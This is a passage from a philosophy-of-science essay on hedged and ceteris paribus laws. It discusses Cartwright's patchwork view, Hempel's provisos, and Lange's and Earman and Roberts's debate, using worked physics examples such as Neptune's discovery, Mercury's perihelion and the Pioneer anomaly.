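Cartwright thinks that laws of nature may have limits of this kind. She describes them as "a patchwork, not a pyramid" in the opening of *The Dappled World*, quoted in *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright*. On this view, each law covers some situations, several laws may overlap, and some situations may have no law at all. She opposes fundamentalism, which *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics* defines as the view that a finite set of laws can account for everything that happens anywhere. The label and the contrast come from Cartwright's *Fundamentalism vs. the Patchwork of Laws* (1994).

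Her best-known example comes from Otto Neurath, a social scientist and leading member of the Vienna Circle, who remarked that a physicist could not predict where a banknote would land if the wind swept it across a square. Mechanics predicts a falling coin's motion well because gravity is by far the largest force on it. A breeze of 5 metres per second pushes a one-euro coin with at most about a tenth of the coin's weight. The same breeze pushes a dollar bill with nearly 20 times the bill's weight if it strikes the flat side, but with less than the bill's weight if it strikes the edge. The force therefore changes greatly as the bill turns, and it also affects how the bill turns.

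Newton's second law for the bill is

m**a** = m**g** + **F**,

where m is its mass, **a** its acceleration, **g** the acceleration due to gravity, and **F** the force from the air. (Bold letters stand for vectors.) Cartwright asks how a physicist is supposed to find **F**. One could film the bill, measure **a** and calculate **F** = m**a** − m**g**. But this guarantees that the equation comes out true, whatever the bill does. As Hoefer explains her objection, the fundamentalist has to take on faith that the calculated force really acted on the bill and that other laws of physics could in principle account for it. Cartwright thinks it better to say that the second law holds only when forces cause the motion, and that nobody has shown this of the bill.

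In *The Dethronement of Laws in Science* (2016), she makes the same point about Lange's condition that no external stresses act on a heated metal bar. She objects that physics has strict rules for assigning forces, such as the formulas for gravity and electric charge, but no rule that leads from "someone is hammering the bar" to a particular stress. If we infer the stress from the bar's odd behaviour, she says, we are no better off than psychoanalysts who infer an unconscious desire from a patient's.

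But there are ways to find the stress without looking at what happens to the bar. Suppose a half-kilogram hammer hits the end of the bar at 4 metres per second and stops in a thousandth of a second. The average force is then

0.5 × 4 / 0.001 = 2,000 newtons.

If the end has an area of 4 square centimetres, the average stress there is about 5 million newtons per square metre. This calculation assumes that Newton's laws apply to the hammer, which an engineer can check using a force sensor calibrated with ordinary weights.

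Similar checks are possible for air forces. Engineers mount an object in a wind tunnel and measure the force needed to hold it still. In principle, they could also put tiny pressure sensors on a banknote and add up the forces over its surface. They would then know **F** before measuring **a**, so the test could show the second law to be false. Cartwright is right that calculating **F** from the motion provides no evidence for the law, but **F** can also be found without using the motion.

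### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The banknote example can support at least three conclusions. The mildest, *intractability*, is that nobody can calculate where the note will land. *Lawlessness* is the claim that no law covers its motion. *Agnosticism* is the claim that we do not have enough evidence to say whether a law covers it.

Nearly everyone accepts that the bill's motion is intractable, but this does not imply that it is lawless. Suppose the bill obeys strict laws and any error in measuring its initial angle doubles every tenth of a second. After three seconds, the error will have doubled 30 times, growing by a factor of about a billion. To predict the angle to within one degree, a physicist would need to know the initial angle to within a billionth of a degree and have similarly precise information about the air. The prediction would be hopeless in practice even though every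 movement followed from a law.

Lawlessness is different from chance. Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of different results, but those probabilities still follow laws. In her *Introduction* to the discussion of *The Dappled World*, Cartwright allows for the more radical possibility that some situations are not subject to any law and what happens in them "happens by hap".

Cartwright defends this mainly as a possibility that scientific success does not rule out. She grants that a great many of the claims of modern physics are true, but argues that exact regularities do not need a universal order behind them. Some people assume instead that physics could not find such regularities unless laws governed everything. Cartwright seems right, since a well-built clock would keep good time even if no law covered the dust outside its case, provided the dust stayed out.

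Cartwright also claims that a patchwork is more likely than laws that govern everything, judging from the world as she sees it. Physicists have a varied collection of models that work in particular places. She says she could think of many reasons why science still looks so patchy if she had independent assurance that laws govern everything, but she would not infer such laws from the patchiness itself. She compares her reply to David Hume's treatment of religion, which holds that people who already believe in a perfect creator can find excuses for the world's flaws, but nobody would infer a perfect creator from a flawed world.

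This argument is weak because people would end up with a varied collection of models whether or not a single set of laws lay behind them. They can solve only a few equations exactly, and they build models for the problems they care about. The variety therefore gives little reason to think that some situations are lawless rather than that their equations are too hard to solve. Lawrence Sklar similarly argued, in a 2003 reply to Cartwright, that the foundational laws of physics can be universal even though scientists need many different concepts and methods.

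### The evidence from hydrogen

Hoefer thinks there is positive evidence for universal laws, and his favourite example is the hydrogen atom. Physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation exactly for one electron and one proton that attract each other electrically. The possible energies are

E = −13.6 / N² electronvolts, where N = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

When the electron drops from the third level to the second, the atom releases

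13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.9 electronvolts

as light. This corresponds to a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which is the red line that hydrogen emits. The real line consists of several lines very close together, which physicists explain by adding relativity and the electron's spin, but the simple equation gives its position to within a few parts in 100,000.

Hoefer also uses hydrogen to argue that equations are more basic than capacities. If we knew only that opposite charges have the power to attract each other, we would expect the electron and the proton to collide. Adding that they also have a capacity to form stable atoms explains nothing until someone writes down the Schrödinger equation. Hoefer can imagine physicists deriving that equation from a deeper one, but not replacing it with a list of capacities.

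That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to do physics with capacities alone. But it leaves open how far the equation applies, since an exact equation can have a limited range. Hoefer appeals to simplicity to settle that question. The same few kinds of particles make up matter inside and outside laboratories, and a hydrogen atom in a spectrometer is much the same as one in a living room. The simplest hypothesis is therefore that the same laws govern matter in both places.

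In a reply published with Hoefer's essay in 2008, Cartwright says that different influences act on the two atoms. The Schrödinger equation applies to an atom only if the Hamiltonian, the term for the atom's energy, represents every relevant influence. In her view, Hoefer assumes without evidence that because physicists can represent some influences in this way, they can represent all of them. She also says that a theory holds wherever its concepts correctly describe every relevant feature, including places that no experimenter has visited, so the boundary she draws is not between the inside and the outside of laboratories.

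This makes her view more plausible, because laboratory physics often works very well elsewhere. Astronomers see the same red line in glowing clouds of hydrogen. Physicists built the first masers, which amplify microwaves, in the 1950s, and in the 1960s astronomers found gas clouds in space that do the same. Nobody had shielded those clouds, but they are so thin that each molecule is alone most of the time. Cartwright can therefore say that they suit the theory as well as a laboratory does, whereas the banknote is in a much more crowded environment.

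### How far to extend a law

The disagreement is then about induction, or what to conclude about new cases from old ones. In a passage Hoefer quotes, Cartwright proposes that if all of a theory's successes lie within a clear boundary, and there is good reason to think the boundary matters, we should not extend the theory beyond it without a compelling reason. She thinks that for many theories in physics, the boundary encloses the situations that fit the theory's standard models. She calls the step from these situations to less orderly ones crosswise reduction, as distinct from downward reduction, which explains large things by their small parts.

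Hoefer objects that following the rule comes close to believing that laws hold only where someone has shown that they hold, which would mean making no inductions at all. To meet Cartwright's demand in the case of petrol burning in a car engine, a physicist would need a quantum-mechanical description of everything in the cylinder. That would also be a very ambitious downward reduction. Most fundamentalists claim only that the particles in the cylinder obey the laws, not that human beings can carry out such a reduction.

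Hoefer suggests that it is more reasonable to demand complete rules for adding particles to a small system, one after another, until the system is large enough to show everyday behaviour. Physicists might have such rules without being able to apply them to an engine. Hoefer admits that quantum mechanics does not yet supply a rule for writing down the Hamiltonian of every system.

His larger concession is that he does not think quantum mechanics or general relativity is strictly true, so the universal laws he believes in are ones physicists have yet to find. He says that if physics had no better theories to come, he would have to accept that Cartwright's view was the more accurate. Sklar more boldly defended current quantum field theory, including the theory of the forces inside atomic nuclei, as close to the truth everywhere. Teller (2004), in *How We Dapple the World*, agrees with Sklar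 that foundational theories are universal in scope, but questions his rejection of a pluralist ontology (roughly, the view that reality does not consist only of what the most basic theory describes). One could therefore accept both universal laws and a pluralist ontology.

Hoefer's reliance on future laws makes his position harder to refute, since no failure of a present theory counts directly against it. Cartwright's position is similarly hard to refute. She says that a theory holds as long as its concepts describe everything relevant, so if a prediction fails, she can say that something outside those concepts was at work. Like Lakatos's imaginary physicist, each side can explain almost any failure after the event.

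The discovery of Neptune shows how both views can claim the same success. When Uranus departed from its calculated path, astronomers inferred the position of an unseen planet that could be pulling it off course. Richard Feynman used the case to show how a correct law helps scientists make discoveries. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Cartwright replies that astronomers had misdescribed the arrangement and its shielding. The explanation became convincing in 1846, when astronomers pointed a telescope at the predicted place and saw the planet. Independent evidence about the air would be just as useful for the banknote.

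### Cartwright's later position

In *The Dethronement of Laws in Science*, Cartwright takes an agnostic position, which is more cautious than claiming that a lawless world is the wiser bet. She separates whether the laws of physics are true from how much they govern, and is willing to grant that they are true. She calls it "speculation" whether there is any systematic order outside suitably structured environments, and says the same of the assumption that every environment secretly has the right structure. She adds, however, that most situations do not seem to have it.

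She cites Gravity Probe B as support, because physicists could not have made a precise prediction if they had been unable to describe some remaining cause of drift. That is a fair account of what the prediction needed, but the team could describe even the unexpected patch torques with existing physics. One case cannot show that physics can describe every disturbance, though it is some evidence that a disturbance nobody has described may still fall within physics.

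Her more recent work puts less weight on truth. A *Book Review* (2026) discusses *The Tangle of Science* (2022), which she wrote with four co-authors. The book traces the reliability of scientific results to the mutual support of many methods, measurements, models and practices. This resembles Hacking's idea of mutual fit, but the support can come from well outside the laboratory. On this approach, anyone using a result in a new setting has to ask what supports it there. The answer does not depend on whether universal laws exist, so Hoefer could ask the same question.

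### Experiments that could help

An experimenter could look for evidence of whether physics covers the banknote by making the problem harder in small steps. They might start with a coin in still air, then use a stiff card, then a banknote, and finally add a breeze. At each step, sensors would measure the force from the air, and a camera would record the motion. If physics covers the banknote and the difficulty is only practical, the gap between the predicted and observed acceleration should shrink as the measurements improve. If no law covers it, there is no reason to expect this, and the gap might stop shrinking while still much larger than the measurement errors.

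A persistent gap between prediction and observation would not prove lawlessness, because the experimenters might have overlooked an ordinary cause such as static electricity. They would have to look for that cause independently, as astronomers looked for Neptune. But if such gaps kept appearing in messy conditions and no cause was ever found, fundamentalism would become much less attractive.

Researchers have taken some of the early steps by filming small, stiff plates as they fall through still water and reproducing their fluttering and tumbling with the equations of fluid flow. Weather forecasters apply versions of the same equations to the unshielded atmosphere, and as measurements and computers have improved, forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade. Forecasters also use rougher rules for clouds and other processes too small for their models, so this is not a pure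 test of fundamental physics. Still, one would expect such progress if the difficulty were mainly intractability. A banknote is more flexible than the plates and the wind in a square is more turbulent than still water, but neither difference seems to place the banknote's motion outside the scope of mechanics.

An agnostic can still decline to accept that laws hold everywhere, because some situations will always lie beyond what physicists can describe. But the agnostic's case gets weaker if that boundary moves whenever instruments improve, because it then looks like a limit on physicists' abilities rather than on the laws. Cartwright replies in her *Introduction* that theories have also failed many times to extend to new areas, and that we should judge each proposed extension on its own evidence. That is sound advice, but it matters how the theories failed. A physicist who gives up because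 a calculation is too long has learned nothing about whether the law holds. Only a failed prediction, made with good independent measurements of the forces, would count against it.

One could also test for lawlessness without calculating any paths. Suppose a machine releases the same banknote 10,000 times in front of a fan, and the experimenters record where it lands. If the proportion of landings in each part of the floor settles and stays the same the next day, the motion follows at least a statistical law, even if nobody can predict any single flight. Cartwright could answer that the release mechanism, the fan and the closed room form a nomological machine, so she would expect steady proportions. To test her claim about the square, the experimenters would have to gradually remove these controls and see whether the proportions still depended on the wind in a regular way.

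## Provisos in deriving predictions from a theory

A physicist who calculates where a planet or a banknote will go must assume that the calculation includes every relevant force. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, called such assumptions provisos. He had helped develop the deductive view of prediction and now saw a gap in it. Someone who breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves close together on long threads would expect them to swing into a straight line. But a strong magnetic field nearby could make them hang parallel instead, and a draught, which the theory of magnetism does not rule out, could spoil the result altogether.

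Saying that the halves will *probably* line up does not help, because supporting that claim would require the theory to include figures for how often draughts and stray fields occur. Hempel pointed out that the theory of magnetism has no such figures.

### Two stars and one assumption

Hempel also considered a double star, in which two stars circle each other. Suppose they have masses m₁ and m₂, stay a distance r apart and move in circles. An astronomer can predict how long each orbit takes in four steps:

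1. The law of gravitation gives the pull of each star on the other: F(gravity) = G m₁m₂ / r².
2. **The proviso:** for each star, F(total) = F(gravity).
3. Newton's second law, F(total) = ma, then gives the accelerations: a₁ = G m₂ / r² and a₂ = G m₁ / r².
4. Solving these equations for circular orbits gives the time per orbit: P = 2π √(r³ / G(m₁ + m₂)).

If two stars are each as massive as the Sun and are as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, their orbital period P is 258 days, which an astronomer can check with a telescope.

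Step 1 needs no proviso, because the gravitational force between the stars is the same whatever else is acting on them. (Hempel assumed that the law of gravitation is about this component force.) Step 3 needs one, because the force in the second law is the total force. A third star or a cloud of gas would change the length of the orbit without making step 1 wrong.

As with the heated metal bar, a term from physics can replace an endless list of everyday conditions. "Force" covers the effects of third stars, gas clouds and magnets, and even the "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences" that Hempel jokingly added. However, "force" is a term of Newton's theory. Hempel thought this was a problem for instrumentalism, the view that theories are merely devices for turning some observations into predictions of others, because the instructions for when to use such a device would have to mention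 forces.

Hempel credited the one-line version of the proviso to the philosopher Michael Friedman, but warned that an astronomer applying it to two actual stars still has to assume that the calculated total includes every influence. The proviso is easy to state but may be hard to check. As with the banknote, the astronomer has to look for other sources of force independently of the motion.

### What provisos add to joint testing

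The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine had already argued that scientists cannot test a hypothesis on its own. To derive an observable result O from a hypothesis H, they need further assumptions, say A and B. If O does not occur, at least one of H, A and B is false, but logic does not determine which.

Hempel drew the stronger conclusion that all of a theory's general principles together imply nothing about what anyone will observe, because the proviso is not among them. The proviso is a claim about these two stars during this period.

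One might object that the proviso is then just one more assumption, like A or B. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, argued that provisos would add nothing new if scientists could use "there are no other relevant factors" as a premise. He inferred that Hempel must have thought this premise inadmissible, because it does not specify which factors are relevant and nobody could list them all. Earman and Roberts think the new point is that the missing premise can only be stated in the theory's own terms. Their reading fits the double star example better, since Hempel was willing to state that proviso in a single line. But when a prediction fails, the proviso, like any other premise, may be the false one, and the failure alone does not show whether it is.

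### Conditions on using a law and conditions on its truth

Lange's main example was a heated metal bar, which may not expand as the law predicts if someone hammers on the end. Adding the condition "nobody is hammering on the bar" would rule out too much, because if the bar lies on a frictionless surface and the taps are gentle, it will slide instead of being squeezed, and the law will still hold. Lange thought the list of exceptions could never be complete because the exceptions have exceptions. How hard a blow must be to count as a disturbance also depends on how accurate the prediction has to be. He concluded that scientists manage without a list because they share an understanding of when to apply the law. He credited Hempel with the dilemma that a hedged law is either false or empty.

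Fodor cited Hempel's argument as a reason to doubt that there are any strict laws. Earman and Roberts think this misreads Hempel and that his argument gives no such reason. They distinguish a condition for applying a law from a "proviso proper", without which the law would be false. The proviso in the double star example is only a condition for applying Newton's laws.

Hempel's text mostly supports those who say he has been misread. He wrote that a proviso belongs to a particular application of a theory and can't be attached to the theory as a whole. Lange explains Hempel's view using the remark that the number of provisos in a law is "indefinitely large", but that remark comes from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Still, the misreading is understandable, because Hempel ended by saying that the idea of the relevant provisos has no precise definition.

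Earman and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on what Hempel meant. Astronomers use Newton's theory to work out how small a stray force must be before they can ignore it. They could not do this if the theory were true only when there were no stray forces. This is a good argument for laws about component forces. It does not work for the law about the metal bar, which is false of a bar that someone is hammering hard. But Earman and colleagues do not count that law, or Kepler's law of ellipses, as a genuine law.

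### Uranus and the missing planet

According to Hempel, when a well-supported theory gives a wrong prediction, scientists tend to suspect the proviso before the theory. They look for disturbing factors of kinds that accepted theories already recognise. If adding such a factor to the description gives correct predictions, they have grounds for blaming the proviso.

His example was Uranus. To predict its path, astronomers added up the accelerations due to the Sun and the other planets:

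**a** = Σ G mⱼ / rⱼ², each term directed towards body j.

When astronomers sum the gravitational forces on a planet, they include only the bodies they have listed. By 1832, Uranus was about half an arcminute from its calculated position, and the error was growing (Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo, 2024, *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*).

Astronomers considered at least six explanations, which *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews. One was that the old observations were bad, but new ones soon disagreed with the tables as well. Another was that a comet had struck Uranus, but a single impact would not explain why the orbit kept changing. A resisting medium and a massive moon did not fit the data either. That left a change in the law of gravitation at great distances, or an unknown planet. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier never doubted the law. He calculated that the planet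 would be at a longitude of 325°58′, and in September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune at 326°57′, about one degree away.

Le Verrier's prediction was only partly accurate. His planet had about twice Neptune's mass, and its average distance from the Sun was 36 times the Earth's, whereas Neptune's is 30 times. The American astronomer Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident". But the predicted orbit was elongated, and in the 1840s it ran fairly close to Neptune's real one. Peirce changed his mind after he calculated Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon and found that this mass explained the path of Uranus. This is stronger evidence than the match in position, because the moon's motion gives an estimate of the mass that does not depend on Uranus.

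Percival Lowell later tried the same strategy. He thought further irregularities in the motions of the outer planets pointed to a ninth planet, and the search he started led to the discovery of Pluto in 1930. However, Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo calculate that Pluto and its moon Charon shift Neptune's apparent position by only a few thousandths of an arcsecond over a full orbit, and affect Uranus even less. Pluto was far too light to have caused the irregularities Lowell thought he saw. Finding an omitted body is therefore not enough, since the body must also have the right effect.

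### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

Le Verrier also worked on Mercury, whose perihelion (its closest point to the Sun) moves slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. When an early version of his calculation disagreed with observation, he admitted he could not tell whether the error was in the mathematics or in physicists' knowledge of the heavens, as Ni reports in *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (2005). By 1859 he had improved the calculation enough to rule out a mathematical error, but a discrepancy of 38 arcseconds a century remained. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 in 1882.

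Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, give a later breakdown. Seen from the Earth, Mercury's perihelion advances by 5,599.74 arcseconds a century. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.64 arcseconds and the pull of the other planets for about 531.54, which leaves 42.56 ± 0.94.

Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a belt of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet in 1859, and newspapers called it Vulcan, but nobody confirmed the sighting. According to *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022), Vulcan would need 1.6 times the mass of Mercury to produce the whole effect, and people would then have seen it easily.

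The astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. If gravity weakens as 1/rⁿ, with n very slightly more than 2, a nearly circular orbit turns by about

π(n − 2) radians per revolution.

With n = 2.00000016, this is 0.104 arcseconds, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. But the formula does not contain the planet's distance, so every planet's orbit would turn by the same angle per revolution. The Earth's would turn by an extra 10 arcseconds a century. Berche and Medina note that Hall's exponent spoiled the results for the other planets.

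In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity adds

6πGM / (c²p) radians per revolution,

where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light and p a measure of the orbit's size (55.5 million km for Mercury). This gives 42.98 arcseconds a century for Mercury and, because p is larger, only about 4 for the Earth. Hall had chosen n to fit Mercury, whereas Einstein's formula contains nothing that one could adjust. Here the proviso was close enough to true, and Newton's law was at fault.

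No one could have told from the failed predictions alone that Uranus and Mercury would need such different explanations. Le Verrier attributed both failures to an unseen planet and was right only about Uranus. His approach to Mercury was reasonable, since the same method had just found Neptune, but astronomers' unsuccessful searches for Vulcan, the planet he proposed, counted against it.

### The Pioneer spacecraft

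Giving up the law too soon would have been the opposite mistake. NASA's Pioneer 10 and 11, launched in the early 1970s, slowed slightly more than expected as they left the inner solar system. The extra acceleration towards the Sun was about 8.74 × 10^-10 metres per second per second, enough to put a spacecraft roughly 435 km from its calculated position after a year. Turyshev, Toth and colleagues recall in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (2012) that many people took this as a sign that the law of gravitation fails far from the Sun.

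Heat was another possible cause. Radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that gives off more heat in one direction recoils in the other. The acceleration is

a = Q / (mc),

where Q is the power of the radiation if all of it goes one way, m the mass of the spacecraft and c the speed of light. For a spacecraft of about 250 kg, 65 watts would be enough. The plutonium generators on each Pioneer produced more than 2,000 watts, so only about 3 per cent of the heat had to be unbalanced.

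Researchers knew about this effect from the start but underestimated it, according to *The Pioneer Anomaly* (2010). *Thermal recoil force, telemetry, and the Pioneer anomaly* (2009) notes that navigators still had no established method for including it in precise calculations. So a physicist can know about a disturbing factor and yet leave most of it out of the total force.

Turyshev and colleagues built a detailed computer model of how heat left Pioneer 10 and checked it against temperature readings the spacecraft had sent back. The recoil from this heat came to about 80 per cent of the unexplained acceleration. A separate estimate of the recoil, based on the spacecraft's radio signals, agreed with the model's within the margins of error. The remaining 20 per cent was not statistically significant, mainly because nobody knew how the paint on the generators had aged. The radio data also fitted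 an acceleration that faded over the years better than a constant one, as expected if heat from decaying plutonium caused it. This evidence is less direct than seeing Neptune through a telescope, but it leaves little reason to change the law of gravitation.

Sometimes scientists never find the disturbing factor. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny oil drops and concluded that every charge was a multiple of one smallest unit. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments but kept finding smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or weak batteries might be responsible, but Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude these and still got the same results. According to Hempel, other researchers could not generally reproduce Ehrenhaft's results, Millikan's unit worked well in quite different applications, and physicists gradually stopped paying attention to Ehrenhaft without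 ever fully explaining the discrepancy. Hempel thought physicists could not treat every conflicting result this way, because a theory no longer predicts anything if its defenders blame every failure on some unspecified disturbance.

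## The objection that hedged laws say nothing

If a law holds only when nothing interferes, its defenders can blame any failure on interference, and it becomes unclear what the law claims. Lange turned this worry into a dilemma. Many statements that scientists accept as laws have exceptions, so they are false at face value. Adding "unless something interferes" removes the exceptions, but the result seems to state no definite relation, and so to be empty.

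Earman and Roberts illustrate the dilemma with the claim that the price of a product goes up when demand rises and supply stays the same. The price may not go up if a natural disaster disrupts the market, if people behave irrationally, or if the sellers don't know that demand has risen. Nobody can list every such exception, so one might just say that the price goes up if nothing interferes. But that might mean only that the price goes up unless it doesn't.

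### When the hedge makes a law empty

Whether a hedged law really is empty depends on what "interferes" means. For Lange's heated metal bar, the law of thermal expansion gives the change in length as

ΔL = k L₀ ΔT,

where L₀ is the original length, ΔT the change in temperature and k a constant for the metal. For steel, k is about 0.000012 per degree, so a one-metre bar that gets 100 degrees hotter should grow by 1.2 mm. Let Fx mean that x is a metal bar that gets hotter, Gx that x grows by the predicted amount, and Ix that something interferes with x. Without a hedge, the law is

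for every x, if Fx, then Gx,

which is false, since a bar in a strong enough clamp does not grow. With the hedge, it becomes

for every x, if Fx and not Ix, then Gx.

Suppose "something interferes" just means that the bar got hotter and did not grow as predicted. Ix then means "Fx and not Gx", and the hedged law is true by logic alone. But "heated bars turn green unless something interferes" is also true on this reading, and neither statement gives any information about bars.

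If Ix instead means that something is pressing or pulling on the bar from outside, the law rules out a bar that is free of such forces, gets hotter and stays the same length. Someone could conceivably find such a bar, so the law is not empty.

"Something interferes" could also mean that some cause or other kept the bar from growing. The hedged law is then not a truth of logic, because a failure might have no cause, but it has very little content. The law about green bars is also true if there is always some cause when a heated bar fails to turn green.

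Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, holds that a hedge is meaningful only if people can justify calling a factor disturbing without first finding out whether the law's prediction came true.

### What replaces the list for the metal bar

For the bar, Earman and colleagues replaced Lange's list of hammers and casings with the condition that no external stresses act on its boundary. One can check this condition without measuring the bar's length, and physicists can also calculate what happens when it is not met. If something presses on the two ends with a pressure σ, then

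ΔL = L₀ (k ΔT − σ/E),

where E is the stiffness of the metal, about 200 billion newtons per square metre for steel. Suppose the 2,000 newtons of the earlier hammer blow were instead a steady push on the same end, which has an area of 4 square centimetres. The bar would then grow by 1.175 mm instead of 1.2 mm. Stopping it from growing at all would take 96,000 newtons, about the weight of 10 tonnes (provided the bar did not buckle). A casing presses on the sides instead and needs a similar term.

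Earman and colleagues say that the law is "rigorously true" under their condition, which is not quite right. An iron bar shrinks slightly when heated past about 912 °C, even if nothing is touching it, because its atoms rearrange. The law needs a further condition about the structure of the metal. But that condition also comes from physics and takes only a line to state, so the example still supports their main point that the law's hedge is definite.

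Lange came to accept that the bar might be a poor example. He thought laws about a single influence, such as Coulomb's law, need no hedge against other influences. If the law of thermal expansion gives only the contribution of heat, which is the first term in the formula above, it needs no hedge against hammers either. His argument requires laws about the net result of all relevant influences, and he offered Boyle's law, which states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature.

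### Psychology and the problem of testing

Definite conditions are harder to find outside physics. Stephen Schiffer, a philosopher of language and mind, discussed the claim that if a person wants something, she will take steps to get it. She may not if she wants something else more, but psychologists can state that exception in their own terms. Earman and Roberts note that many physical conditions, such as a small stroke, could also stop her without corresponding to any belief or desire. Schiffer concluded that such sentences do not state definite propositions. Fischer Servi's *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* reports that Schiffer argued in 1991 that the standards by which people accept psychological statements do not support the usual picture of statements that correspond to facts. Fodor replied in the same issue of the journal *Mind* that one can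 say what would make these laws true.

Earman and colleagues give less weight to this objection about meaning. They allow that the idea of a hedged law might be meaningful even if nobody can define it in simpler terms. They think the decisive objection is that nobody can test such a law.

Suppose a psychologist accepts that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and learns that something is an F. It does not follow that it is a G, or even that it is probably a G, because the law contains no estimate of how often things interfere. To get a prediction, she has to add the premise that nothing is interfering in this case. If there is a way to check that premise, she can write it into the law in place of the hedge, and the law becomes strict. If there is no way to check it, any test of the law depends on an untestable assumption and so is not a genuine test.

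Defenders of hedged laws have suggested that a strong correlation between F and G would be evidence for such a law. Earman and colleagues answer that the correlation supports only a precise statistical claim about a particular population. Others have suggested that a hedged law is acceptable if scientists can independently explain every exception. But many white substances are safe to eat, and there is presumably a good chemical explanation for each one that is not. It doesn't follow that white substances are safe to eat, other things being equal.

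The example of the white substances is convincing, but the main argument has a gap. A vet can check one pigeon for a broken wing and another for oil on its feathers without having a condition that covers everything that might ground a bird. So people may be able to check for interference case by case even if no finite condition could replace the hedge in the law. Earman and colleagues could reply that the vet has ruled out only the problems she thought of. That is true, but the astronomers who looked for whatever was disturbing Uranus could also look only for things they had thought of, although they knew from their theory that they were looking for a source of force.

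### What could replace hedged laws

Earman and colleagues also need to explain what scientists are doing when they say things like "other things being equal, smoking causes cancer". If someone asks an oncologist why she says this rather than that smoking prevents cancer, she can answer that lung cancer is more common among smokers, and that in the laboratory, compounds from tobacco smoke turn normal cells cancerous at a higher rate. Both claims are definite, and researchers know how to test them. On this view, the hedged sentence is a rough abbreviation for the evidence, and there is no further law that the evidence supports.

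Earman and Roberts treat social science in a similar way. Their example is the sociologist Jeffery Paige's 1975 study of political activity among agricultural workers. They suggest reading its result as a correlation, from 1948 to 1970, between cultivators' level of political activity and their economic relations with the people who did not cultivate the land. The correlation holds among groups that are alike in certain other respects, such as their closeness to progressive urban parties. This statement specifies the period and the factors to hold constant, so it doesn't need a hedge. It can still help explain particular events by pointing to their causes or supplying relevant statistics.

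Earman and Roberts accept some generalizations that have exceptions. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the entropy of a closed system does not decrease, yet tiny violations are visible through a low-power microscope, in the jiggling of small particles in a liquid. Physicists can show from the behaviour of molecules that violations large enough to notice without a microscope are extremely unlikely. Earman and Roberts call such a generalization a "near-law", because "true in almost all cases" has a precise meaning for it. They regard an economist's "other things being equal" as a sign that nobody has found a near-law yet. In their view, the hedged statement belongs to an unfinished theory and may help guide further research.

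This is how they account for the success of biology and economics. Earman and colleagues suspect, as Woodward does, that explanations do not need laws, although they call this a "hunch" and admit that "the way ahead is not clear". Claims about what would have happened do not always need a law either. We can say that the water in a cup would have been salty if it had come from the Atlantic, because nobody has purified it and nearly all unpurified Atlantic water is salty, even if that is not a law of nature.

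Woodward also denies that there are any ceteris paribus laws, but he keeps the generalizations of these sciences as causal claims about what would happen under interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the difference between this position and accepting non-universal laws may be partly terminological. Woodward and his co-author Christopher Hitchcock admit that one could read their account as a new account of laws.

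Causal claims seem a better replacement than abbreviations for evidence. Earman and colleagues recognise that the oncologist might keep all her evidence but stop saying that smoking causes cancer, perhaps because she discovered that a common cause explained the correlation. She could not consistently do this if the sentence merely abbreviated her evidence. They suggest that the sentence might also express her commitment to a research programme that explains cancer in terms of smoking. But it is more natural to say that she believed something about the effects of smoking and now thinks it was false. A causal claim need not be vague, either. "Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer in this population" needs no hedge to be compatible with some lifelong smokers never getting the disease.

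### Interference and excuses

Lange agrees that a hedge can make a claim worthless. He imagines someone who says she can run a four-minute mile. She fails, and explains that she meant "except on this track". After the next failure she adds "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". Her listeners soon realise that she has not committed herself to anything.

He argues that scientific hedges are different because researchers in a field largely agree on what counts as interference. They can teach this understanding to students and discuss it openly when a dispute arises. Even the runner's hedge could be meaningful if she named a muddy track, an injured leg and anything similar as exceptions. A twisted back would then be a fair excuse, but its being the third Sunday in March would not.

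Lange thinks it is unreasonable to demand a complete list. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that no rule can fully specify its own application, because people would also have to know how to apply the specification. Earman and Roberts reply that this applies to the rules for using words but not to statements. Nobody can write down every rule for using the word "red", yet "this apple is red" is a complete statement. Someone who said it could not avoid being wrong by adding, "I didn't mean that it was red even if someone had painted it green."

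Their reply shows that laws do not have to contain hedges just because language depends on unwritten rules, but it doesn't show that a hedged statement has no content. Lange gives the example that no one became a commissioned officer in the eighteenth-century British navy without being an aristocrat, unless they were an aristocrat's protégé, committed fraud, distinguished themselves by gallantry, "or something like that". The routine promotion of ordinary sailors with no connections would count against this claim. Earman and colleagues accept that the claim seems perfectly meaningful.

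Earman and Roberts also worry that a scientific community could quietly change what it counts as interference whenever new data came in. They compare this to astrologers who insist that only qualified practitioners can tell when the time of birth determines personality. Lange answers that a community could just as quietly reinterpret an explicitly worded law. In both cases, the protection comes from being able to give reasons that do not depend on saving the law. That seems right, though explicit wording makes a change easier for outsiders to notice.

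### A kind of interference nobody has met

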